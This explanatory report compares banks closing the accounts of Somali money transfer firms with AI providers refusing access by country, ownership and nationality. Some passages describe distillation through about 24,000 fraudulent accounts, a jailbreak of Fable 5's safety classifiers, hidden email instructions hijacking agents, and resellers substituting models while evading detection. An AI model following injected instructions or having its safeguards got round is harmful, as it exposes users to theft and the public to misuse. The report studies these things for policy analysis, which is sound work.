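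Treasury's definition of de-risking leaves out some of the harm. It covers "wholesale, indiscriminate decisions about broad categories of customers" but not careful decisions about the risk of a particular customer. The correspondent in the illustrative calculation looked at one account, estimated its risk and closed it. Treasury might not call that de-risking, but the hotel owner would still lose her access to dollars.

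The same calculation gives a rough idea of which recommendations could help. Better identity systems might reduce the cost of monitoring, but the correspondent would expect to lose $30,000 a year on the account even if monitoring were free. Clearer and more consistent supervision could do more. If it convinced the correspondent that the chance of a fine was one in 20,000 instead of one in 1,000, the account would make an expected profit of $2,500.

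## Closed bank accounts of Somali money transfer firms and aid charities

The hotel owner in Samoa has a local bank that can look for another correspondent when it loses one, but Somalia had almost no banks in 2013. Most money from relatives abroad arrived through money transfer operators, which send small sums abroad, often for migrants, and need a bank account to do it. *Safer Corridors Rapid Assessment* (Thompson, 2013), a study for the British government, cites an estimate that these relatives sent at least $1.2 billion a year, compared with about $800 million in foreign aid. Banks in Britain, the United States and Australia nevertheless closed many of the firms' accounts, and charities working in the same places also had trouble with their banks.

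### How £100 gets from Manchester to Mogadishu

Thompson describes a typical transfer:

1. The sender hands £100 in cash to a local agent of a Somali transfer firm, who may also run a shop or an internet café.
2. The agent tells a colleague in Mogadishu to pay the recipient, who gets a text message and collects the money in dollars. The Manchester agent now owes the Mogadishu agent.
3. The Manchester agent collects cash from other senders and, at around £3,000, pays it into the firm's British bank account.
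4. The bank converts the pounds into dollars and sends them to a clearing house, typically in Dubai, which settles debts across the firm's network.
5. A Somali importer buys goods in Dubai on credit from the clearing house, sells them at home and repays the debt by giving cash to the Mogadishu agent. The agent uses this cash to pay recipients.

The importer's trade supplies the banknotes in Somalia, so none have to be sent there. British law did not require a transfer firm to have a bank account, but a firm without one could not wire the pounds it collected in Manchester to pay its dollar debt in Dubai.

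A transfer firm's bank sees a £3,000 deposit and a payment to a company in Dubai, but not the 30 people who each sent £100 or the 30 who received it. It has to trust the checks by the firm and by a clearing house in a place with lighter regulation. An AI provider sees more, because it receives every request that a business customer's users make, even if it doesn't know who they are. It can examine the suspicious requests before deciding whether to drop the customer.

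### Barclays' decision

HSBC stopped serving money transfer firms in late 2012, which left Barclays as the largest British bank that still did. In May 2013 Barclays announced that it would keep only 19 of its 165 remittance customers, according to Gibson (2014). A trade association quoted by the Africa Research Institute (2013) put the number of affected companies at up to 250, perhaps because it counted other money businesses, such as currency exchanges. Barclays gave the companies it was dropping two months' notice at most. It later extended some deadlines, but by mid-October only one Somali firm still had its account, according to Lochery (2014).

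Barclays said it did "not want to unwittingly facilitate" money laundering or terrorist financing. It pointed out that regulators had fined other banks hundreds of millions for such failures, according to FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*. Barclays faced the same expected-cost calculation as correspondent banks.

The EastAfrican's *Money transfer firm Dahabshiil wins injunction against Barclays* (2013) reported that Barclays denied choosing customers by where they sent money and said the issue was their controls. Yet a legal summary by Mondaq (2014) describes a decision to reduce exposure to the money transfer trade, "particularly" to customers sending money to Somalia. Barclays also had no specific concerns about the businesses that took it to court. If weak controls were the reason, one would expect the bank to have found some at those firms.

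### The High Court case

Dahabshiil, the largest of the Somali transfer firms, sued Barclays under competition law, which forbids companies from abusing a dominant market position. It asked the High Court for an interim injunction, an order that would keep its account open until the trial. To get one, it had to show that there was a serious issue to try, that compensation paid later could not make up for the harm, and that it would suffer more without the order than Barclays would with it.

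Dahabshiil presented evidence that Barclays had about 70 per cent of the market for banking services to money remitters. Barclays did not rebut that figure, according to Wolters Kluwer's *United Kingdom*, an analysis of the ruling. The bank argued instead that it had an objective justification for leaving the market, but Mr Justice Henderson left that question for the trial.

The other two points were easier to decide. No other bank would take Dahabshiil or its fellow claimants as customers, so they would probably have had to close before a trial. Barclays was unlikely to lose money by serving them a little longer, and the firms offered to cover any loss, according to Bristows' *High Court grants injunctions against Barclays in a non-FRAND competition case*. Henderson granted the injunction on 5 November 2013.

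Dahabshiil and Barclays settled in April 2014, before the trial, and Dahabshiil agreed to leave the bank after a transition period. A person familiar with the settlement said neither side paid anything as part of it, according to a report carried by Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site. Dahabshiil gained time to look for another bank, but no court decided whether Barclays had acted lawfully.

Dahabshiil's argument worked partly because the other banks had already left, which made Barclays look dominant. Had ten banks each held a tenth of the market and all refused, Dahabshiil would have been just as stuck, but it would have struggled to show that any of them was dominant. A business that loses access to one AI model would face the same difficulty, since several companies sell comparable ones. (Rules on notice and reasons for closures are a separate protection.)

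### Closures in other countries

American banks began closing Somali firms' accounts before Barclays did. In December 2011, Sunrise Bank in Minnesota reported that it had handled $111 million for 15 Somali firms, and it then closed their accounts. *Somalia's lifeline under threat*, a 2013 blog page with later updates, reports that Merchants Bank of California closed Somali firms' accounts in February 2015, and that firms resumed service by carrying cash.

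Most Australian banks had started projects to drop certain transfer firms by the time of Thompson's study. The heads of compliance at two of the country's four largest banks accepted that this might hurt families in poorer countries, but saw a global regulatory risk they could not reduce.

In 2015 the World Bank surveyed governments, banks and transfer firms in the G20 countries to measure the trend in account closures. Few companies replied, which limited the survey's conclusions, according to GPFI's *Report on the G20 Survey on De-Risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015). The survey confirmed that banks were closing accounts, more in some countries than in others. According to American Banker's *Remittance firms must educate bank partners to stave off de-risking*, both banks and transfer firms reported more closed or restricted accounts between 2010 and 2014. A low response rate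 can bias the results either way, because firms that have lost their accounts have a strong reason to reply, but firms that have gone out of business can't.

The World Bank's survey on correspondent banking the same year had similar results. More than 69 per cent of the banking authorities that replied said the loss of correspondents had hit transfer firms and other remittance companies hardest. Small and medium-sized domestic banks came next, at 44 per cent.

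The most detailed American evidence is in *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report covers transfers to Haiti, Liberia, Nepal and Somalia. The office interviewed 12 of the 18 firms that handled most of this market. All 12 said that they or their agents had lost bank accounts in the previous ten years. Two of the four Somali firms had lost all their corporate accounts.

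GAO also surveyed banks, and 193 replied. Only seven had served firms sending money to any of the four countries between 2014 and 2016, and three of those seven had closed at least one such account. That is too few banks to give a reliable closure rate, but it shows how few a rejected firm could turn to. Banks told GAO that transfer firms brought in little profit and needed expensive monitoring. Some also feared being punished for what a customer's customer did, even if the bank had made careful checks.

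### Cash couriers and borrowed accounts

Nine of GAO's 12 firms used couriers or armoured trucks to move cash within the United States or abroad. Some did so because they had lost accounts, and others because bank fees had risen so much that a truck was cheaper. Somali firms described flying cash to the United Arab Emirates, where a clearing house could pass the value on to Somalia. The practice is legal, but it exposes couriers to theft. Some Somali customers also disliked having to carry cash to firms that could no longer take cheques or online payments.

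One firm serving Haiti said that couriers and trucks had raised its monthly cost of collecting money from agents from $15,000 to $90,000. The extra $75,000 would be 0.75 per cent of the money sent by a firm moving $10 million a month, but 7.5 per cent for a firm moving $1 million, which is more than the roughly 5 per cent that Somali firms in Britain charged their customers. An increase that a large firm might absorb could therefore force a small one to close.

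Thompson counted about 17 companies serving the route from Britain to Somalia, and most of the 12 smaller ones had operated for some time without direct access to a bank. They became customers or agents of a bigger competitor that still had an account. This put another company between the bank and the sender, much as a reseller comes between an AI provider and a banned customer who returns through it.

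Criminals got around the closures by using the bank accounts of ordinary trading companies. In one British case, a man with a fraud conviction failed the official test for running a money service business. His friends, relatives and business associates then apparently opened a series of trading companies. They paid criminal cash into the companies' bank accounts and sent its value abroad through larger transfer firms. They did this more than 15 times and laundered over £20 million. Britain's National Crime Agency thought the method was becoming more common as transfer firms lost their accounts. A bank that refuses all transfer firms would not stop this method, because the account holders claim to run other kinds of business, such as selling furniture.

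Cash also makes enforcement harder. Anyone taking more than $10,000 out of the United States must report it, but the form does not record whether the money is a remittance, and it may list Dubai as the destination when the money is going to Somalia. GAO therefore asked the US Treasury to assess how the shift to cash affected its ability to detect crime. According to GAO, Treasury's study found that firms sending cash to Somalia still had to register, keep records and run anti-money-laundering programmes. But the authorities have fewer ways to check that a firm has met these duties when no bank handles the money.

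### Whether less money reached Somalia

In 2013 and 2014 many people expected disaster. ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian news service, carried a warning of "devastating consequences", and the journalist Martin Arnold wrote that remittances were expected to "fall dramatically" if Barclays left. The British government disagreed, noting in an October 2013 factsheet (which appears in Hiiraan Online's *UK*, 2013) that earlier closures in the United States, Australia and other European countries had not caused a humanitarian catastrophe. In March 2015 the government's *UK-Somalia Remittance Factsheet* (2015) called the market "fragile" but resilient and said money was still flowing.

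US Treasury officials also saw no evidence of a fall in remittances. World Bank estimates of money sent from the United States to Haiti, Liberia and Nepal generally rose between 2010 and 2015. But the World Bank publishes no such estimate for Somalia, where the closures were worst.

A fall of a third in transfers from Britain to Somalia could easily have gone unnoticed, because estimates for the route differed almost tenfold. For 2012, the financial regulator's data put transfers at about $40 million, while firms' own records suggested about $380 million. The regulator's figure left out many transfers because not every firm had to report its volume. A complete collapse would have been harder to miss, because so many Somali families depended on the money for food, medicine and school fees. The evidence is therefore good enough to reject the worst predictions, but it can't show that the closures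 had no effect on the amount sent.

The price of sending money from Britain to Somalia seems to have risen only slightly after Barclays announced the closures. It averaged 5.14 per cent in the first quarter of 2013. In the third quarter, after the announcement, sending £120 cost 5.65 per cent, according to Rift Valley Institute's *Challenges for the Somali money transfer sector*. That is about 60 pence more, if the two figures are comparable, and it was still cheaper than sending the same sum to Kenya or Ethiopia. These prices don't cover the years after Dahabshiil left Barclays.

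Most of the American firms told GAO that they had kept their fees the same or raised them only slightly, and had cut other costs or accepted less profit. Over half said the loss of accounts limited their growth. According to the World Bank (2022), the global average price of sending $200 rose from 7.37 per cent in late 2015 to 7.60 per cent in mid-2016. This small change in a global average is weak evidence about the effect of closures in a few countries.

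The senders in GAO's six small groups were generally satisfied, although some mentioned delays or trouble sending large sums. They all still used transfer firms, so the groups would not have included anyone who had stopped using them. Much of the measured burden fell on the firms and their couriers, and a study of only prices and totals would not have captured it.

### Charities with accounts they can barely use

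Aid groups depend on the same transfer firms. After the 2011 famine in Somalia, a programme sent $110 million through these firms to help 1.5 million people buy food and other necessities. So closing a transfer firm's account can make it harder for a charity to deliver aid, even if the charity's own bank has no complaint about the charity.

Many charities have trouble with their own banks as well. Two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had difficulty using financial services, according to a survey published by the Charity & Security Network (2017), which commissioned the research. Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits* gives a breakdown:

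| Problem | Share of non-profits surveyed |
|---|---|
| Delayed wire transfers | 37% |
| Higher fees | 33% |
| Refusal to open an account | 10% |
| Closed account | 6% |

Account closure was the least common of these problems. ACAMS Today reports that some delays lasted several months, which can be nearly as bad as a refusal when the payment is for something seasonal, such as winter blankets. Banking trouble was constant or regular for 15 per cent of the organisations. The headline figure of two-thirds is less alarming because it also includes groups that had problems only occasionally, and some delays and higher fees may have had ordinary causes.

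Official records contain little about these difficulties. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) generally did not require the groups it funded to report banking problems unless they affected a project. According to the Charity & Security Network, GAO checked about 1,300 of these groups' reports and found that the few mentions of such problems lacked useful detail. AI providers' statistics have a similar gap, because a count of bans leaves out customers who keep their accounts but face repeated checks or blocked requests.

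Charities' trouble with banks was still one of the main concerns of the US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking.

### Who bears the burden

Barclays' decision could fall mainly on migrants without any intent to discriminate. If a bank drops firms that send money to Somalia, nearly everyone affected has family or friends there. About 101,000 people born in Somalia lived in England and Wales in 2011, and many made sacrifices to support relatives. Charities faced a similar pattern. The finance director of a large faith-based charity said in 2012 that many banks considered Muslim charities a risk. One person's account can't establish how often religion influenced banks' decisions, but a charity has little chance of proving or disproving that it did when a bank doesn't give its reasons.

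Some transfer firms told GAO that their banks gave no reason for closing their accounts. Others said that their bank had blamed pressure from regulators. Either way, the firms learned of nothing they could fix. A firm can add identity checks if a bank objects that they are missing, but it can't resolve an objection to Somalia itself.

The banks had some reason to worry about crime. US Treasury officials said that some Somali transfer firms had moved money to help al-Shabaab, an armed group that the United States considers terrorist. In 2013 Britain's financial regulator publicly censured one Somali firm, Qaran Express, for mixing customers' money with its own. This put customers at risk if the firm failed, though it is not evidence of laundering. Rift Valley Institute's *Remittance transfers to Somalia* therefore overstates the firms' record when it says there were no documented breaches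 of financial regulations. In reported British prosecutions, the known transfers to support terrorism in Somalia had gone through two companies, one of which had since closed. Those cases are a much stronger reason to investigate the two companies than to deny bank accounts to the rest.

Banks say they may choose their customers, and both governments agreed. Britain called Barclays' decision "a private commercial matter", and the US Treasury said it could not order banks to open or keep accounts. This position is reasonable for a single bank, which would have to pay the fine if a customer turned out to be a launderer. It is less convincing when every bank makes the same choice in response to the same laws, because the firms then lose access to the banking system without any public body deciding that they should or anyone having to justify it.

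Some banks and transfer firms proposed sharing the risk. If a bank carried out agreed checks on transfers to fragile countries, regulators would promise not to punish it for a crime that slipped through. US Treasury officials were reluctant because they worried that criminals might exploit the exemption and wanted banks to judge each risk for themselves. Britain planned a "safer corridor" to Somalia, a payment route with stronger checks from sender to recipient. By March 2015, almost two years after Barclays' announcement, the project had produced preliminary design options.

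## AI access refused by country, ownership and nationality

AI providers openly choose customers by country, whereas Barclays denied that it had dropped Somali money transfer firms because of where they sent money. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the places they serve, and they refuse people elsewhere whatever those people want the model for. Since 2024 the exclusions have grown to cover companies with owners in unsupported countries and those companies' staff abroad. In October 2026 some Russian passport holders living in supported countries also lost access to Claude, although nobody has confirmed that their nationality was the reason.

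### OpenAI's 2024 block

China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were not on OpenAI's list of supported countries in 2024, but developers there could often use the API anyway. OpenAI had enforced its limits only lightly, according to a Chinese newspaper cited in *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported that OpenAI warned developers that June that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries starting 9 July.

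An OpenAI spokeswoman told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from regions where it did not support access. She gave no reason for the block in her statement.

The block applied to the place a request came from, which is not always where the customer is. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received a warning and tried to comply. He had several API keys for different projects and could not tell which one was causing the problem. After he asked repeatedly, OpenAI's support staff told him that the requests came from China or Hong Kong. They made up about 5 per cent of his traffic. They apparently came from a small program he ran on Cloudflare, a company with servers all over the world. He had to work out for himself how to stop them.

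### Anthropic's rule on owners and employers

A company can get around a rule about location by opening a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic said Chinese companies were doing this, and it extended its ban to organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. The ban covers any organisation in which companies based in such regions directly or indirectly own more than 50 per cent.

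The 50 per cent figure is only one example of control, so Anthropic could presumably also refuse a firm in which a Chinese investor holds 40 per cent but appoints most of the board. Longer chains of ownership are harder to judge. If a Chinese parent owns 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a German start-up, the parent can control the start-up but has only a 36 per cent economic share in it. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement how it would treat this case.

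American sanctions law has a similar ownership test, which banks have applied for years. It treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own at least half of it. Those parties are on a government list, and a company can challenge its listing. Anthropic's rule instead counts ownership by any company headquartered in an unsupported country, including companies that no government has accused of anything.

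Anthropic was the first major American AI company to adopt such a rule, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule could cost the company "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue and that rivals might win some of the lost business, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Correspondent banks, by contrast, mostly closed small accounts that earned them little. The executive's remark about rivals suggests that Anthropic chose the rule itself, because a legal ban would have bound them too.

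The rules also bar staff of a company registered in an unsupported region from using Claude, even if they work in a supported one, according to *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) by Meduza, a Russian news site that operates from exile. Meduza compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's page on supported regions and found them identical, although Russian media had presented the restriction as new in November 2026.

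Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers and the people who use their products to follow the policy as well. A firm that sells a homework app built on Claude would therefore break its contract by serving a pupil in Moscow.

The written rules lead to some odd results. The people in this table are invented.

| Person | May they use Claude? | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian tourist in Moscow | Not until she leaves | Where she is |
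| Polish accountant in Warsaw who works for a Russian bank | No | His employer |
| Engineer at a German firm with a 60 per cent Chinese corporate owner | Not for the firm | Her employer's owner |
| Russian citizen in Auckland who works for a New Zealand firm | Yes | The rules don't mention nationality |
| The same Russian, if he opened his account in Moscow | He risks a ban | Where he created the account |

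### Identity checks and the Russian passport complaints

By April 2026, Anthropic had begun asking some Claude users for identity documents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Anthropic says the checks help it prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with the law. A request may appear when someone opens certain features or during "routine platform integrity checks", so users can't tell from the request alone whether Anthropic suspects them of anything. An outside company, Persona, collects and stores the documents and selfies. Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal.

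A wave of Claude account bans that began on 1 October affected users in Russia, where Anthropic's rules already barred access. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reports that they included Roman Maresov, head of e-commerce at the Russian technology company Yandex. Another banned user had paid $200 a month for more than a year and connected through a server in Helsinki. Users in Hong Kong, which Anthropic doesn't support either, reported similar bans. These customers had broken Anthropic's rules, whether or not they had done anything harmful with Claude.

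It is uncertain how many people in Russia lost their Claude accounts. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) reported an estimate that Anthropic might have restricted about 90 per cent of active users in Russia. Life.ru's *Claude закрывает двери* (2026) traces the figure to Ivan Kopylov, a technical lead at the Russian company MWS AI, who put it at "up to" 90 per cent and included people whom Anthropic had only asked for identification. His estimate is weak evidence because he has no access to Anthropic's records.

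The complaints from outside Russia are different because the people making them appear to live where Claude is available. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen in New Zealand on a four-year visa who used Claude for work. He wrote on Reddit that Anthropic banned him immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport, two days after it had taken his subscription payment. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. Many Russians, including opponents of the war, moved to those two countries after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so a rule based on passports would block some people who left to get away from the Russian state.

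Nationality has not been confirmed as the cause. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its report, and its policy on supported regions does not mention citizenship. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone was responsible. (A US government order in June 2026 did concern foreign nationals, but it is a separate matter.)

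The timing suggests that the passport contributed to the ban. But Anthropic may have asked for it because it already suspected the account, perhaps because the user had once connected from Russia or through a VPN. The New Zealand user might also have created his account before he moved, and Anthropic bans accounts created in unsupported places. Or the company may have treated a Russian passport as a sign that the user lived in Russia unless other documents showed otherwise. This would fit Meduza's observation that the banned users living abroad had no residence permit where they lived.

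Meduza reported that some Chinese citizens passed the same check, although China is also an unsupported country. This suggests that Anthropic does not reject all passports from unsupported countries, but it could still treat Russian and Chinese documents differently. The complaints are also a poor sample, because Russians living abroad who passed the check would have little reason to post about it.

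A user in Georgia published a letter from Anthropic that closely resembles the notice Belo received in April, before Anthropic reversed Belo's ban. The letter appears to be a standard text, and it doesn't specify which rule the user broke or what evidence might clear them.

Anthropic could settle the question by comparing the ban rate for Russian passport holders in supported countries with the rate for other users whom it asked for documents for the same reasons. If it banned 60 per cent of the Russians and 10 per cent of the others, the likely explanation would be nationality or something closely tied to it. If the rates were about equal, the complaints would probably reflect who had posted on Reddit.

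### The case for excluding whole countries

Anthropic mainly argues that authoritarian governments can compel even honest companies to help them. Anthropic can't detect such pressure from a company's requests to Claude, which may look ordinary. It also fears that companies under such control could build applications for military and intelligence services. Anthropic presents the exclusion as a way to serve American and allied interests as well as to prevent misuse.

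Anthropic also has a more specific reason, which is to prevent copying. A developer can send a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach alone, so Anthropic would find it difficult to identify one of these accounts from its volume of use.

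All three companies were Chinese and already excluded, so the figures also show how much the regional rules failed to prevent. Identity checks might work better against such networks. An operator can cheaply invent 24,000 email addresses, but would have to spend much more to find 24,000 people with valid passports who will sit for a selfie. The checks also require innocent customers to hand over their documents.

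Providers may also be legally required to refuse access. US sanctions, for instance, forbid most business with Iran and North Korea, and violators could face heavy penalties. Such duties explain part of the list of unsupported countries, but not the ownership rule, which Anthropic adopted before its main rivals.

These arguments are much stronger for a Chinese AI company than for a Russian translator living in Tbilisi. A government can pressure its citizens abroad, for example through their relatives at home. But it could do the same to a Russian who works for an American bank, and Anthropic's written policy does not exclude that person. If Anthropic did ban people because of their nationality, it would need a reason it has not yet given.

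### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

Excluded users can still buy access to an American model from a reseller, which forwards their requests through its own accounts with the provider.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which they define as resellers that serve restricted regions using their own credentials and do not disclose how they reach the model. In papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which had used at least one shadow API. They then searched other public code for the shadow APIs' web addresses and found 17 services and 187 papers that had relied on them.

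They then tested three popular services, each selling access to eight models, between September and December 2025. Their main method was fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with the known answers of many models. Eleven of the 24 products failed because their answers looked most like those of a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but differed from it considerably. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest services and missed 5 per cent of the substitutions, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 failures.

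Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model. One charged OpenAI's full price. A fingerprint can't prove which model was running, but its customers were probably paying for an expensive model and receiving a cheap one.

A buyer can also get the right model in a worse form. All three services passed the fingerprint test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their versions answered about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the model bought directly from Google. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have turned off or reduced the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money. Someone who asked such a service about a drug dose would see no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

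In a newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They chose questions that the real models usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong, asked each one five times, and compared the results with those from the official services. Seven of the ten cheap resellers gave significantly different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. At one cheap reseller, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 70 per cent correctly, compared with 99 per cent for the official model.

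Price is still an unreliable guide. If price made no difference, a gap as large as the one between seven and two would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy in the 24 products they studied. A dishonest reseller can also pass the test. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, a reseller that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of a cheaper OpenAI model escaped detection 96 per cent of the time.

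Some resellers may also overcharge. Providers bill by the token, a short piece of text. For identical requests, five of the 20 services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to each request. Wu and colleagues could compare bills with account balances at six services and confirmed that one had charged for the extra tokens. They could not tell whether that service had added hidden text to the requests or just inflated the count.

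A reseller can also drop part of a long conversation without telling the customer, which *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) calls "silent truncation". A lawyer who pasted in a 90-page contract might then get confident advice based on the first 60 pages.

### What happens to buyers' data

Neither study measured what resellers did with their customers' messages. A reseller of this kind has to decrypt each request before forwarding it, so it can read and keep everything the customer writes. It could do this while returning perfect answers, so testing the answers would not reveal it.

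Customers also have little chance of holding anyone responsible. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers finished their paper. Customers of those services may not know who now has their messages or how to get them deleted.

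Wu and colleagues checked for tampering, with fairly reassuring results. They screened 3,332 answers to coding and setup requests for malicious software or links and confirmed no cases. Four services returned instructions to use software tools after the researchers had switched tools off, but they did not do so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. However, a dishonest reseller might behave well in simple tests and interfere only with longer or more valuable work.

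Excluded users may also get different services from the ones in this study. Wu and colleagues sent all their requests from the United States and left out resellers that had no English website or accepted only cryptocurrency. Someone in China or Russia might be most likely to use the resellers they left out.

### Whether excluded users moved

Competitors expected OpenAI's Chinese customers to change provider in 2024. Alibaba and Zhipu AI posted notices inviting them to switch, according to BNN Bloomberg, and Baidu also courted former OpenAI users. These invitations are not evidence that developers switched, and none of the reports gives the number who did.

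The research papers are better evidence that people use resellers to get around restrictions. Most of the researchers who relied on shadow APIs worked at institutions in places such as China, where providers limit access. But some may have chosen a reseller because it was cheaper or accepted a local payment method, and others may never have had an official account to lose. Measuring displacement properly would require following the same people before and after a block, which no published study has done.

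Some people also stay with the same model. The Russian subscriber with a server in Helsinki used Claude for over a year from a country where Anthropic did not offer it. Until October, getting around the regional rule took him some effort and perhaps a little money for the server, and Anthropic was mistaken about where he was.

### Whether the replacement was less safe

A user who is refused access but hides their location and keeps using Claude gets the same model with the same safeguards, and Anthropic can still examine the account. Someone who uses a reseller may get a different model and shares their messages with a stranger. An open-weight model on the user's own computer can be the most private choice, but no company can notice if the user is planning a crime.

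In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of three open-weight models from DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the safest of the three complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. The public would be less safe if a person with bad intentions switched from one of those American models to DeepSeek's.

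CAISI also tested AI agents, which carry out tasks such as reading and answering email. An attacker can hide instructions in an email for the agent to follow. Agents built on DeepSeek's safest model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. Lawful users of these agents could have their passwords stolen as a result.

These results cover one company's models, which are now more than a year old, and newer open-weight models may do better or worse. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in promoting American products. A bigger difference is that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, however well it scores.

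A Western company's official model can be unsafe too. Zhang and colleagues disguised harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. With one kind of disguise, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while the versions sold by the three resellers scored about 0.67. The resellers' versions may have been less harmful only because they were less capable. For GPT-5-mini, the difference sometimes went the other way. On one test, a reseller's version scored 0.04 and OpenAI's scored 0.02, both very low.

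Most excluded users never send a request like these. For a programmer in Minsk or a student in Shanghai, the more likely harms are wrong answers, inflated bills and a lack of privacy. A Chinese user who moves to a domestic chatbot also gives their conversations to a company that the Chinese government can force to share data. Anthropic cites this danger as a reason for its restrictions.

The exclusion makes the most sense against companies that want to copy a model. A scammer can write the same message with a worse chatbot, but a developer that wants to reproduce Claude's abilities needs Claude's answers. If resellers send that developer answers from a small open-weight model under Claude's name, the copy will be worse and Anthropic loses nothing.

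## The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic chose its own rules on countries and ownership, but in June 2026 the US government imposed a much broader restriction. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so that night it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

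### From Amazon's report to the order

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. They are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing security flaws in important software. Fable 5 was for the general public, with safety classifiers meant to block requests that could help someone break into computers.

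Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around those safeguards (a "jailbreak") and reported it to Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

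The two sides give different accounts of that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no other details. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. A senior official later blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

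Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in an "is-informed" letter, which his department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but that none had been as broad as this one. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

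This reason fits the order poorly. Anthropic already refused customers in China and Russia, so the order mostly affected people elsewhere. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, whereas his order covered all foreign nationals. Lutnick could have defended the wider scope by pointing out that Chinese companies had already used thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around Anthropic's regional rules. But the order probably wouldn't have stopped such fraud, since a spy who can pose as a Singaporean can likely pose as an American too.

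The department's authority was also doubtful. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access.

### Why Americans lost access too

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a German engineer working in Seattle, and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign, so checking passports would not always have been enough to determine who could use the models.

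Anthropic had begun asking some users for identity documents that spring, but it had no way to check everyone's nationality within hours. Even a check that correctly identified 99.9 per cent of 50 million foreign users would have let 50,000 through, and each might have counted as a violation.

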